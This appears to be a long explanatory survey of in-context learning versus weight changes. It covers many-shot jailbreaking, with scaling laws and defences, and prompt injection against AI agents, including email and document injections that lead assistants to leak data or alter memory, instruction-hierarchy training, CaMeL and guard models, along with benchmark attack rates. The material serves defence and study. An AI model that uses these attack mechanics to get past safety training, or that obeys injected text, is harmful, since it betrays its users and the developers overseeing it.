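The improvement applies only to facts that someone has expanded in this way. Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026), in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, used the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash and added a second set of facts without such expansions. Expanding the first set did not help the model with the second. As an alternative, they trained the model to reason in writing about facts stored in its weights, rewarding correct answers. This training helped on both sets. On some questions that combine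 two facts, the model did about as well as with all the documents in its context.

Pure reversals remained much harder. When asked who directed the film, the reasoning model can propose a name, recall what it learned about that person and check whether the description fits. This sometimes worked, but the checks were unreliable, and accuracy stayed well below that achieved with the facts in context. The method also depends on context, because each fact the model writes down becomes part of C, where the model can use it in either direction through attention.

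Weights can store reversible facts. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) tested a diffusion language model, which can use text on both sides of a gap instead of predicting only from left to right. The model did not show the reversal curse with any amount of training data tested. The reversal curse seems to come from training in one direction, which is how nearly all current language models are trained.

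Researchers agree less about why contexts and weights generalise differently. *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs in weights*, an early study, found that small transformers trained on artificial data applied general rules to what was in their weights, but compared new items with individual examples in their context. Models pretrained on natural language also applied rules in context, and larger ones did so more. *Comparing the learning dynamics of in-context learning and fine-tuning in language models* reports that medium-sized models keep rich internal representations of their inputs when they learn from context. Those representations might leave more detail available for an unexpected question, but the finding doesn't establish that they cause the difference in generalisation.

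In-context learning isn't always better than fine-tuning, even for material that is new to the model. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, used both methods to teach 18 open models artificial languages whose grammar they had defined, with the same strings (up to 1,024) for each method. They then checked whether each model gave grammatical strings a higher probability than ungrammatical ones, including near misses.

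On new strings from the same language, fine-tuning did better than in-context learning for most models, though in-context learning came close in some. On different languages, both methods did equally well, and succeeded only when the new language was similar to the original. In-context learning results also varied much more between models, and depended on which tokens made up the language, even when the grammar stayed the same.

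These findings are compatible with the ones about facts because the tests measure different abilities. Learning a grammar requires picking up regularities that recur in every string, and repeated small corrections to the weights are well suited to that. Reversing a fact requires using a single statement in a way the model was never trained to use it. Ghosh and colleagues also tested fairly small models, with at most 13 billion parameters, and in-context learning improved with size while fine-tuning did not, so larger models might narrow the gap.

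### Persistence, cost and reversibility

A context affects only the requests that include it, while a change of weights affects every later use of the model. A weight change can therefore harm performance on other tasks even when it works as intended. Skianis and Likas tested the small Qwen model on the five tasks it hadn't been adapted to, with examples in its prompt. Edits by Fable 5.1 lowered its average accuracy on these tasks by 6 points, edits by Gemini 4 Argon by 13, and fine-tuning all the weights by 11. Some of this loss occurred because the detectors in the smaller edits responded more to the format than to the task. They typically reacted about two thirds as strongly to other tasks in that format as to their own. Edits for two separate tasks rarely worked together in one model.

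Large edits could do far worse damage. After one such edit, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model could add seven perfectly, but its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, rose from 12.9 to 270. None of the edits to fewer than 100,000 weights raised perplexity by more than 5%.

As Ghosh and colleagues point out, fine-tuning requires a lot of computation during training, while a context requires it during use. Suppose that the examples add 1,000 tokens to every request, and that fine-tuning takes as much computation as processing 10 million tokens. The examples will then have used as much computation as fine-tuning after 10,000 requests, or later if the server stores and reuses their keys and values. In the study by Skianis and Likas, an edit cost between about one and seven dollars with most editors, which is cheap for a task that someone runs all day but wasteful for one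 that comes up twice.

A developer can undo a context by leaving the text out of the next request, but undoing a change of weights requires a copy of the original weights or a record of the change. The record can be tiny, such as the old values of the 8,512 weights in a typical edit by Fable 5.1. Finding out what an undocumented change does is harder. Skianis and Likas looked for the detector-and-vector pattern in 47 of the simpler edits and then applied only the part that matched it. In 37 cases, this part kept at least 90% of the edit's accuracy. In five others, the pattern was present, but the edit worked through different changes.

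A company whose prices change every morning has good reason to put the price list in the context, where staff can read and replace it. A company that sorts millions of messages a month into the same categories, always in the same format, has more reason to fine-tune, provided it first tests the new model on its other work.

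## Can a long context undo what safety training taught?

Training a model to refuse harmful requests changes its weights θ once, for every user. Each user then supplies a different context C, and the output y = M(x | C; θ) depends on both θ and C. If a context contains enough examples of an unwanted behaviour, that behaviour can return even though the weights have not changed. Researchers call this many-shot jailbreaking, where a jailbreak is any input that gets a model past its safety training. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) reports that Anil and colleagues found the effect in 2024 in models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Meta.

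The Bayesian account suggests that safety training may lower the prior probability of an unwanted behaviour without removing the model's knowledge of it. Examples in the context would then raise the behaviour's posterior probability, as they do for any other task, and more safety training would only increase the number of examples needed to bring the behaviour back. But training might also make the model respond less to such examples, or remove the knowledge, and either could prevent the behaviour from returning at all.

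### A scaling law with a prior in it

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, tried to tell these possibilities apart without looking inside the model. They derived a scaling law, here a formula for how the probability of a behaviour grows with the number of examples n:

p = (P₊^(Kn+1) ρ₊ + P₋^(Kn+1) ρ₋) / (P₊^(Kn) ρ₊ + P₋^(Kn) ρ₋)

The plus sign marks the task that the examples show, and the minus sign marks everything else. ρ₊ and ρ₋ are the priors, P₊ and P₋ are the probabilities of one such example under each, and K measures how much each example counts. This is the posterior predictive formula again, simplified by assuming that all examples are equally informative.

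Suppose P₊ is 0.8, P₋ is 0.2 and K is 1, so that every example multiplies the odds by four. If training lowers the prior of the behaviour from 0.5 to 0.001, its probability without examples falls from 0.50 to 0.20. Five examples bring it back to 0.50, and ten raise it to 0.80, the same as ten examples would have produced without the training. Halving K would double the number of examples needed. If training instead reduced P₊ to 0.3, no number of examples could raise the probability above 0.3.

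Arora and colleagues tested the law on small transformers trained on a version of GINC, the synthetic documents of Xie and colleagues. This version drew equally on five hidden Markov models, and the fitted priors were roughly equal, as they should be. The researchers also fitted the law to the first 5% of each curve and used it to predict the rest. The typical error was 4.9% of the average probability, compared with 6.2% to 11.4% for three formulas without a prior.

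### What post-training changed

To imitate safety training, Arora and colleagues fine-tuned these transformers on documents from only one of the five sources, which should suppress the other four. With enough fine-tuning, the fitted prior shifted abruptly to the favoured source, though larger models needed more before this happened. Small amounts of fine-tuning changed the prior strongly but changed the models' knowledge of each source much less.

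Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model to prefer one output in a pair over the other, had broader effects. It changed the fitted knowledge of all five sources and made the model worse at predicting even the favoured source. The more DPO the researchers applied, the worse all four formulas fitted. So the idea that post-training changes only the prior describes light fine-tuning better than it describes DPO.

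The researchers then compared Meta's Llama 3.1 8B base model with the Instruct model post-trained from it, using a set of harmful requests and three tests of undesirable personality traits. The Instruct model had lower fitted priors for all of these behaviours, but with enough examples the fitted posterior approached certainty in both models. Arora and colleagues take this as further evidence that instruction tuning changes the prior and not the knowledge of the task, perhaps because it uses so much less computation than pretraining.

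This conclusion depends on their formula being the right one, because nobody observes a prior directly. We can see the behaviour return without any formula, but we need one to separate the model's prior from its knowledge. On seven instruction-tuned models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, the four formulas fitted about equally well, with average errors between 16.0% and 16.8%. A power law, which contains no prior, therefore describes the data just as well. Arora and colleagues acknowledge this and do not claim to have proved that language models are Bayesian learners.

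### Examples and steering on one scale

Developers can also influence a model without changing θ or the text in C. In activation steering, they add a vector to the residual stream during the forward pass. To make the vector, they average a layer's activations over inputs that show a behaviour and subtract the average over inputs that show its opposite. They multiply the vector by a chosen strength m before adding it, and a negative m steers the model away from the behaviour.

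*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* proposes a single equation for both kinds of influence:

log-odds of the behaviour = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

N is the number of examples in the context, and b is the log-odds with no examples and no steering, which acts as the prior. The constant a measures how strongly steering affects this behaviour, and γ measures how strongly the model responds to examples. The exponent contains a discount α between 0 and 1. Each example would add the same amount if α were 0, but later examples add less when α is above 0. Wurgaft and colleagues used the same discount for training steps.

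Steering adds the same amount whatever the context contains, so the equation treats it as a change in the prior. Examples supply the evidence. The behaviour becomes more likely than not once the log-odds pass zero, which happens at

N* = (−(a·m + b) / γ)^(1/(1−α))

This example uses invented values, with no steering (m = 0) and α = 0.5, so the evidence from N examples is γ√N. If b is −6 and γ is 1, the crossover comes at 36 examples, because √36 = 6. Stronger training that lowers b to −12 moves the crossover to 144 examples. The last column of the table keeps b at −6 and halves γ instead.

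| Examples | b = −6, γ = 1 | b = −12, γ = 1 | b = −6, γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.002 | 0.000006 | 0.002 |
| 16 | 0.12 | 0.0003 | 0.02 |
| 36 | 0.50 | 0.002 | 0.05 |
| 64 | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| 144 | 0.998 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 256 | over 0.999 | 0.98 | 0.88 |

As long as γ stays fixed, stronger suppression delays the change but does not prevent it. A delay longer than the context window would be enough in practice, but windows have grown a great deal. In a window with room for 10,000 examples, b would have to be below −100 to keep the crossover outside the window, which means odds of about one in 10⁴³ before the first example. No realistic amount of training would make a behaviour that improbable.

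Lowering γ is more promising, because at γ = 0 the crossover never happens. The table also shows why a developer should measure the whole curve. Two models can both reach the crossover at 144 examples for different reasons, and the one with the lower b would look much safer in a test without examples.

The researchers tested the equation mainly on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using five personality traits that the model's training suppresses, including narcissism and the belief that life has no meaning. For each trait, the model answered yes or no to whether it would say each of 1,000 statements. The researchers varied the number of examples from 0 to 128 and used 33 steering strengths. They fitted the equation's four constants to some of the strengths, then predicted the model's probabilities at the others. The correlation between predicted and actual values was 0.98 on average, and 0.97 for the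 crossover points.

Models of similar size from two other families had overall correlations of 0.97 and 0.98. Llama 3.1 70B also had a correlation of 0.98, but this larger model adopted the traits after only a few examples. The correlation fell to 0.87 for traits that the model already tended to show.

These figures are impressive for an equation with four constants, but the held-out data came from the same model and the same traits, at steering strengths between or near the ones used for fitting. They support the shape of the curve more than the equation's ability to predict when an untested behaviour will return. Agreeing with a nasty statement is also very different from carrying out a harmful request. The equation holds only for moderate steering. At large strengths, the model's answers drifted towards chance even with many examples, and in phi-4-mini-instruct, a smaller model, steering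 had no clear effect.

### Training that weakens the response to examples

According to Ackerman and Panickssery, the 2024 work found that fine-tuning did not change the slope of the curve. It made the unwanted answer less likely at the start (a lower b in the equation), but each further example had as much effect as before (the same γ).

Ackerman and Panickssery got a different result with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They fine-tuned all its weights on about 4,000 examples. Some showed a context full of unwanted behaviour followed by an appropriate final answer, and others were ordinary conversations and number sequences to continue. Two other language models rated the answers the fine-tuned model gave after 48 examples of unwanted behaviour, or 28 for the third set in the table. Where their ratings differed, the table gives a range.

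| Test set | Appropriate answers before fine-tuning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, as in training | 54–56% | 98% |
| Harmful requests, second source | 71% | 99% |
| Harmful requests, third source | 78–79% | 96% |
| Insults, as in training | 3–4% | 97–100% |

Without any examples, the original model answered appropriately 92% to 99% of the time, so its failures came almost entirely from the context. Two of the sets of harmful requests were not used in fine-tuning, so the fine-tuned model is unlikely to have simply memorised the right answers.

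The slope also became much flatter. On three sets, further examples no longer made the unwanted answer more likely. On the set of harmful requests used in training, they still did, though more slowly. Ackerman and Panickssery project that failures there would begin at around 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens. This is four times the 8,192 tokens they tested, which is a very short context by current standards. The experiment is good evidence that training can lower γ, but much weaker evidence that it can lower γ enough to prevent failures in a model with a million-token window.

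They attribute the difference from the earlier work to their training data, which included contexts from which they had removed the standard markers that separate one speaker from another. They report that without these contexts, the fine-tuned model did not generalise beyond its training set.

Other studies also suggest that post-training changes more than a prior, though not always in a helpful direction. *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (2026) scored how closely models followed the ideal predictor as examples accumulated. For Ministral 3 14B, the score fell from 0.47 in the base model to 0.39 after instruction tuning and 0.36 in the reasoning version. For Qwen3 30B, it fell from 0.45 to 0.31 and 0.33, respectively. The tuned versions were also more likely to start failing tasks they had already solved, with 39 and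 54 such cases for Ministral compared with 9 for its base model. Instruction tuning had not reduced accuracy, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed these problems.

*The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) measured how much models rely on the general frequency of words when they predict the next one. Of 13 post-trained models, 12 relied on it significantly less than their base models did, and larger models also relied on it less. The paper measured a prior over words, not behaviours, and much of the training was for mathematics and reasoning. Still, if training a model to reason makes it attend more to its context in general, it could make safety training harder.

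### What defences cost

A developer needs a low γ for unwanted behaviour and an unchanged γ for everything else. A model that ignored all its examples would not pick up unwanted behaviour from them, but it would also be useless for many other tasks.

Ackerman and Panickssery checked for this with a task that gives no instructions. Each example pairs a string of ones and zeros with the matching string of "odds" and "evens", and the model has to work out the rule. The fine-tuned model did as well as the original with 1 to 64 examples. It also refused harmless requests less often, and its scores on a standard test of conversation did not differ significantly from the original's. It did worse in long, friendly conversations, where the judges preferred the original's replies 52% to 59% of the time and the fine-tuned model's 18% to 23%. Ackerman and Panickssery attribute this to style and expect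 that more varied training conversations would reduce the gap.

They also tried activation steering as a defence, using vectors meant to help the model tell its own words from the user's. The steering either had no useful effect or disrupted normal learning from the context along with the unwanted kind. This does not contradict the equation, which concerns vectors for the behaviour itself.

Another defence changes the context C and leaves the weights alone. In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) add one example of a harmful request and a refusal after the user's question. They use the same example for every question and every model. The table gives the share of harmful requests that an automated classifier judged successful after 32 examples of unwanted behaviour.

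| Model | No defence | One refusal added |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.5% | 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 39.5% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.2% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5% | 4.2% |

Across four kinds of attack and two sets of requests, the average for Llama fell from 76.7% to 2.8%. Two methods that retrain the model reduced it only to 33.3% and 30.3%. In the models tested with up to 256 examples, the added refusal kept working throughout. All four kinds of attack predate the defence, so these figures do not show how well it would work against an attacker who knew about it.

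One refusal can outweigh 32 examples of compliance, but its effect depends on its position. On Llama, the attack success rate was 58.0% when the refusal came at the start of the context, 42.5% when it came in the middle and 4.2% when it came at the end. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) follows Xie and colleagues in treating the examples in a defensive prompt as Bayesian evidence. These results are strange on that view, because position should not matter and one example could outweigh the others only if it were far more informative.

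Chen and colleagues prefer an explanation based on gradient descent. Building on Dherin and colleagues' theorem, they argue that harmful examples act like steps of harmful fine-tuning, while the refusal acts like a large step in the opposite direction that moves the model's representation of the question back. This can't be right as it stands, because the refusal comes after the question, and in these transformers it can't change the representation of anything before it. It can affect only the positions that follow it, where the answer begins.

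After reading the harmful examples, Llama could evidently still tell harmful requests from harmless ones, and a refusal just before the answer made it act on the difference. If that refusal had simply made another refusal likely, Llama should also have refused more harmless requests, and it hardly did. Its rate of needless refusals rose from 9.0% to 9.2% on one test and from 8.0% to 8.4% on another, whereas one of the retraining methods raised these rates to 28% and 17%.

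The added example had little effect on general ability. Llama's average over seven benchmarks fell from 33.9 to 33.6, compared with 32.1 and 31.3 for the retraining methods. The main results don't include a separate score for tasks learned from examples, so the effect on ordinary in-context learning is less certain than in Ackerman and Panickssery's experiment.

Developers can also check the text with a separate classifier that has its own weights, but these classifiers do worse on long inputs too. *LongGuard* (2026) found that their detection rate for unsafe content was about 50 percentage points lower on texts of 32,000 tokens than on texts of 250. Most of the drop came from dilution, where a little unsafe content is mixed into a lot of harmless text. On the longest inputs, the classifiers caught roughly 67% instead of 25% when unsafe content filled more of the text. A context full of unwanted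 examples is therefore easier to catch than the average figure suggests, though about a third would still get through.

### Current models

GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro resisted many-example contexts better than the small open models even without a defence, but newer models have replaced both. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 covers a much stronger model. In conversations where a simulated user gradually steers towards something harmful, that model did about as well as its predecessor, Claude Mythos 5. None of the evaluations listed in the card's table of contents varies the number of examples, so it gives no estimate of γ.

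Context can protect a model as well as undermine it. Anthropic tested the same weights with and without the system prompt of its chat product. On harmful requests in seven languages, 94.67% of responses were harmless without the prompt and 99.53% with it, so the prompt cut failures by a factor of about eleven. Needless refusals rose from 0% to 0.34%. Both tests excluded the monitoring that Anthropic adds in production.

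The length of the context can itself complicate such tests. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) found that agents' refusal rates shifted unpredictably as their contexts grew, and that some models refused more after enough padding. A drop in refusals after 200 examples could come partly from the examples and partly from the extra length. A developer can separate the two effects by varying the number of examples and filling the rest of each prompt with neutral text, so that all prompts have the same length.

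## Can a model give text from different sources different authority?

In a many-example attack, the person who makes the request also writes the unwanted examples. An agent's context C also holds web pages, emails and tool results by people who are neither its user nor its developer. Birhan, Rostamzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *COPEX*, a benchmark of attacks on agents, write the context at step t as

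cₜ = (system instruction, user's task, tool descriptions, tool responses so far)

The model receives the four parts as one sequence, without the commas that separate them on paper. Only other tokens in the sequence, such as the markers that the harness places between the parts, show who wrote what.

Prompt injection works when a model gives text more authority than its source should have. Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise a web page about bicycle repair, and a sentence on the page asks for all summaries to be in rhyme. If the summary rhymes, the model has treated text from an untrusted source as an instruction. This is indirect prompt injection, because the page's author has no access to the assistant. In direct prompt injection, the user writes the text. For example, a company may tell its chatbot to answer in plain prose, and a user may get it to rhyme by telling it to disregard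 that instruction.

*Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) distinguishes two errors. A model can treat untrusted content as an active instruction when it should only read that content, or it can let the content override an instruction with more authority.

Rhymes are harmless, but agents can also send messages and open private files. In June 2025, researchers at Aim Labs disclosed a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a company's emails and documents. An attacker could email instructions that led the model to reveal sensitive information, even if the recipient didn't click on anything. Microsoft had fixed the flaw in May and knew of no customers whose data had been stolen.

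Earlier that year, the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that hidden instructions in a document could change what Google's Gemini stored in its long-term memory. Google rated the risk low because the attack needed the user to take part and Gemini notifies users when its memory changes. But an injection that reaches stored memory can keep influencing the model in later conversations that don't include the document.

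### The comparison with SQL injection

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) that the weakness is inherent in current language models. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. In an SQL injection, a website visitor types part of a command into a form field meant for, say, a name. If the website pastes that text into a longer command, the database may carry out what the visitor typed.

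Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries. The website sends the database a command with a blank in it and sends the name separately. The database parses the command before it fills the blank, so nothing in the name can become a command. SQL injection peaked around 2010 and is now rare on websites.

A language model has no separate step that identifies the instructions before it reads the data. Its attention heads compute keys and values for a web page with the same weights that they use for the system prompt. David C therefore expects that prompt injection may never have a complete fix. He compares the model to a confused deputy, the security term for a privileged program that someone without those privileges can trick into misusing them. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable". He suggests that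 a language model may be a poor choice for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

The architecture doesn't guarantee that a model will give text from different sources different authority, but the error rate could still be low. A model that only predicts the next token can learn to tell a list of antonyms from a French glossary, and it might learn to tell a user's request from a sentence on a web page in much the same way.

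A low success rate may be enough for an attacker, though. Anthropic gives the example of one malicious email sent to a thousand inboxes, each with an agent that summarises the mail. If every agent has an independent 0.1% chance of obeying the email, the attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A database with parameterised queries would not fail this way, no matter how many visitors tried.

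### Why the model can't simply ignore retrieved text

A model that gave retrieved text no influence would be safe from indirect injection, but it couldn't summarise a page or answer a question about a contract. A model that ignored only the instructions in that text would still be much less useful. Recipes and repair guides consist of instructions, and a user may ask an agent to set up a program by following its manual.

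Codex likewise follows the coding conventions in a project's AGENTS.md files. If the user downloaded the project from a stranger, the stranger wrote those conventions. A text's authority should therefore depend on both who wrote it and what the user asked for. No fixed rule about the form of a sentence can determine that, which is a good reason to try training models to judge it.

### Training a model to rank its sources

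Wallace and colleagues, at OpenAI, proposed in 2024 that models should learn an instruction hierarchy, a ranking of sources that determines which instruction wins in a conflict. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, also at OpenAI, put the system message first, then the developer's message, then the user's, and tool results last. They define correct behaviour by narrowing down the set of possible responses. B₀ contains every response, and Aᵢ contains the responses that the i-th source would accept. Going down the ranking,

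Bᵢ = the responses in both Bᵢ₋₁ and Aᵢ, if there are any

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁, if there are none

Suppose a developer requires prose, the user asks for French, and a web page contains an instruction to write verse. French prose satisfies the developer and the user. No response is both prose and verse, so the model should ignore the page's instruction.

If the developer had not mentioned prose, the model could answer in French verse, and the rule, taken literally, would have it follow the page's request for verse. A ranking prevents a low source from overriding a higher one, but it doesn't prevent the other error in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, treating the page as a source of instructions at all. For example, a hidden request to forward private messages may not contradict anything the user has said. Guo and colleagues do class tool results as untrusted, but the model must also learn that such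 text has no authority unless a higher source has given it some.

They trained GPT-5 Mini, a small OpenAI model, as follows:

1. A language model writes a task. It consists of a high-ranking instruction, such as a ban on revealing a PIN, an empty slot for a lower-ranking message, and a short program that checks whether a response obeys the instruction.
2. An attacker model without safety training fills the slot. It tries a message on the current version of GPT-5 Mini, learns whether the attack worked, and revises the message within a fixed number of tries.
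3. GPT-5 Mini responds to the final message several times, and training makes the responses that pass the check more likely.

The attacker's weights never change, but its attacks get harder because it practises on an improving model.

Guo and colleagues then paid 127 people to attack the models by hand. The attackers could refine their messages after each failure, and those who succeeded shared a bounty, usually $510.

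| System | Tasks on which the attacker succeeded | Success per attempt | Average attempts per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 36.2% | 1.5% | 33 |
| After hierarchy training | 11.7% | 0.4% | 52 |
| After training, with a monitor | 7.1% | 0.2% | 43 |

The monitor is a second copy of the trained model that checks each response for violations.

This is good evidence, because the attackers adapted to the defence and had a reason to try hard. But they attacked the same types of short task that the model had trained on. The evidence about agents comes from fixed attacks. On OpenAI's internal test of injections through tools, the share of attacks resisted rose from 44% to 100%, but on the public test CyberSecEval 2 it rose only from 88% to 91%. Guo and colleagues also trained an automated attacker against the finished model, without updating the model's weights. The attacker's success rate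 started low and climbed throughout its training, though more slowly when the monitor was on.

The training made the model slightly worse in ordinary use. Its scores on science and mathematics questions hardly changed, but its win rate against an older OpenAI model fell from 71% to 66%, and its score for user preference fell from 0.46 to 0.40.

The training set also includes harmless requests that look forbidden, such as a question about a password that isn't confidential, and refusing one counts as a failure. When Guo and colleagues left these requests out of training, average robustness rose slightly, from 94.1% to 95.7%, but helpfulness on safety-related conversations fell from 77.3% to 61.3%.

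### Labels for trusted and untrusted text

A ranking of sources is of little use if the model is wrong about who wrote a sentence. Suppose a model follows 99% of requests that it attributes to the user and 1% of those it attributes to a web page. If it gives a sentence on a page a 1% chance of being the user's, it will obey the sentence about 2% of the time. If the page's author imitates the user well enough to raise that chance to 50%, the model will obey half the time. These numbers are invented, and a real model may not separate the question of who wrote a sentence from the question of whether to follow it, but the example shows why an attacker might imitate the user. In one test, Guo and colleagues used messages that contained a fake system message, and training made the model more resistant to them.

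Developers can label data more clearly by having the harness put retrieved text between tags, or alter it throughout so that it looks different from instructions. David C cites work at Microsoft in which such techniques made prompt injection harder. He still describes them, like training, as attempts to add a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that doesn't have one.

Another method repeats the trusted instruction after the untrusted text. This made the original GPT-5 Mini more robust but slightly less capable. After hierarchy training, add-ons of this kind added little robustness and reduced the model's capability by more than before, and some made both worse.

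Tags are still tokens in the sequence. Wu and colleagues proposed in 2024 to put the label into the vectors themselves:

starting vector = vector for the token + vector for its source

The word "rhyme" on a web page would then enter the residual stream as a different vector from "rhyme" in the user's request. The harness sets the source vector, so no wording on the page can change it. This comes closest to the separate channels of a parameterised query, but it guarantees only that source information is present at the start. The later layers must still learn to use it, and they may do so imperfectly.

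*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tested this kind of label in models trained on five levels of authority. The labels mainly changed how readily the model refused, and had less effect on how accurately it resolved conflicts between sources. Evidently, the model must recognise that two instructions conflict as well as know the source of each.

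### How current models do in tests

Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 gives the most detailed recent figures. One set comes from a benchmark that the security company Gray Swan built with government institutes and model developers. The benchmark has 37 scenarios in which an agent could do irreversible harm, such as deleting data or sending money, and 1,804 injection attacks from public competitions, which Gray Swan chose because they worked on several models.

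An attacker had a 0.1% chance of success against Fable 5.1 with one attempt and a 1.0% chance with 15. With 15 attempts, the chance was 4.8% against Claude Opus 5 and 9.2% against Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most robust model from another company. It was between 24% and 53% against most of the rest.

These attacks did not adapt to the models in the comparison. Anthropic left out models that had been targets in the recent competitions, because attacks written for a particular model tend to work better on it. The conditions also differed somewhat, since the Claude models ran with Anthropic's general blocking classifiers but without its defences against injection, while the other companies' models ran as offered to the public, with whatever safeguards that included.

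Scores on different versions of the benchmark aren't comparable. Schneier (2026) quotes results from July in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, when the attack success rate within 15 attempts was 2.0% for Opus 5 and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. By September, the benchmark had nine more scenarios, 670 more attacks and a different treatment of blocked requests, and the rate for Opus 5 had more than doubled.

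Anthropic also reports tests with more determined attackers. The safeguards in the table are detectors that check tool results for injected instructions before the model acts on them. For browser use, they also include a classifier that can block dangerous actions.

| Setting | Where the attacks came from | Success per attempt | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | attacker trained on the test scenarios against earlier Claude models | 9.26% | 2.05% |
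| Coding, stronger attacker | trained for longer on the same scenarios | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Computer use | attacker optimised on the test scenarios | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| Browser use | written against Claude Opus 4.7 and reused | 2.64% | 0% |

The stronger coding attacker had 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. It succeeded at least once in 38 of them without the safeguards and in 36 with them. Anthropic calls this a stress test, because a real attacker would rarely know the exact scenario or get 200 tries without anyone noticing. The result is still a reason to be cautious about the 1.0% on the fixed benchmark. The zero for browser use calls for the same caution, because those attacks were not tailored to Fable 5.1 or its safeguards.

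The stronger attacker succeeded only on requests answered by Claude Opus 4.8, an older model. Anthropic's system passes requests to it when a classifier detects high-risk cybersecurity content. About 64% of requests in this test were passed on, which implies that the attacker succeeded on nearly nine in ten of them. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. That doesn't show that Fable 5.1 would have resisted the others, because the classifier did not select requests at random.

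The text in C affected which θ produced the answer. A safeguard against one kind of misuse had made another kind easier. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, blocks about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests than Fable 5.1. Fewer requests should reach Opus 4.8 as a result, so this weakness may be reduced.

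A more capable model isn't always more robust. With reasoning on and without the extra safeguards, the stronger coding attacker succeeded on 90.93% of attempts against Opus 5 but only 19.47% against the smaller Claude Sonnet 5.

TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports low failure rates for GPT-5.6 when prompt injections come directly through chat and higher rates when they come through tools and outside content. OpenAI describes GPT-5.6's successor, GPT-6 Astra, as "significantly more robust to prompt injections" than GPT-5.6 Sol.

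In *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Simula objects that Anthropic quietly reported a decline in resistance to prompt injection beneath a reassuring headline. Simula found similar declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 and treats them as a pattern across the leading companies.

Birhan and colleagues report less favourable results. They ran 25 types of attack on nine models, keeping the rest of the agent the same so that differences would come from the model. On average, 64.4% of attacks succeeded, with rates ranging from 44.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 81.6% for Grok 4.3. The attacks were fixed, and they ran each scenario only three times per model.

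These rates differ from Gray Swan's because they come from older models, two of them very small, and because some of the attacks never pass through the model's context. One type of attack redirects the agent's network connection to a different service, and it worked regardless of the model in use. Training a model to rank its sources can't help against attacks that aren't in its context.

### Limiting what untrusted text can cause

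David C concludes that developers should assume an attacker will sometimes control the model's output, and use ordinary software to limit what that output can do. He recommends a rule from an online exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under this rule, a model processing text from some party has only the privileges that the system would give that party. An agent that reads emails from strangers could then use only the tools that the developer would give a stranger.

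That rule would prevent an assistant from reading a supplier's website and then sending an invoice. CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, allows some combinations of this kind by separating the plan from the data. Suppose that a user asks an agent to send an invoice to the address on a supplier's website:

1. One model reads only the user's request and writes a short program: open the website, find the address, send the invoice there.
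2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the website and returns the address.
3. An ordinary program, the interpreter, runs the steps and keeps a record of where each value came from. Before it sends the invoice, it checks the record against rules that a developer has written, for instance that invoices may go only to approved addresses.

Text on the website can't add a step to the plan, because the model that wrote the plan never read the website. That text can still cause the second model to return a wrong address, so the interpreter checks before sending.

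On AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday agent tasks with injections in the data, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with a security guarantee, compared with 84% for an agent without the defence. Even an attacker who knew the design would gain nothing by rewording the injection, because the guarantee doesn't depend on a model's judgement. CaMeL is the closest equivalent to a parameterised query in current work on agents.

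The guarantee applies only to behavior the rules cover. If the user asks for a summary of the bicycle page, the second model might still follow instructions on the page to write it in rhyme or leave out a safety warning. Rules about tool use would not detect either. The design also suits tasks whose steps are clear in advance. If a user asks an agent to do whatever the landlord's latest email requires, the plan can't be complete until a model has read the email.

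Many products rely instead on separate models to detect attacks, like Anthropic's detectors. In the benchmark by Birhan and colleagues, a guard model read each user request, tool description and tool response and either allowed or blocked it. Across eight types of attack, this reduced the average success rate by 48.8% relative to no scanning. The guard checked tool descriptions only when a tool was first registered, so it would miss later changes to them. It could also keep a tool's response from reaching the model, but could not undo what the tool had already done.

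A guard is also a model and can make mistakes, so it is better as an addition to fixed limits than as a replacement. David C is especially wary of filters that look for known attack phrases, since an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. He also recommends logging failed tool calls, because an attacker will usually need several tries.

### Private information in ordinary answers

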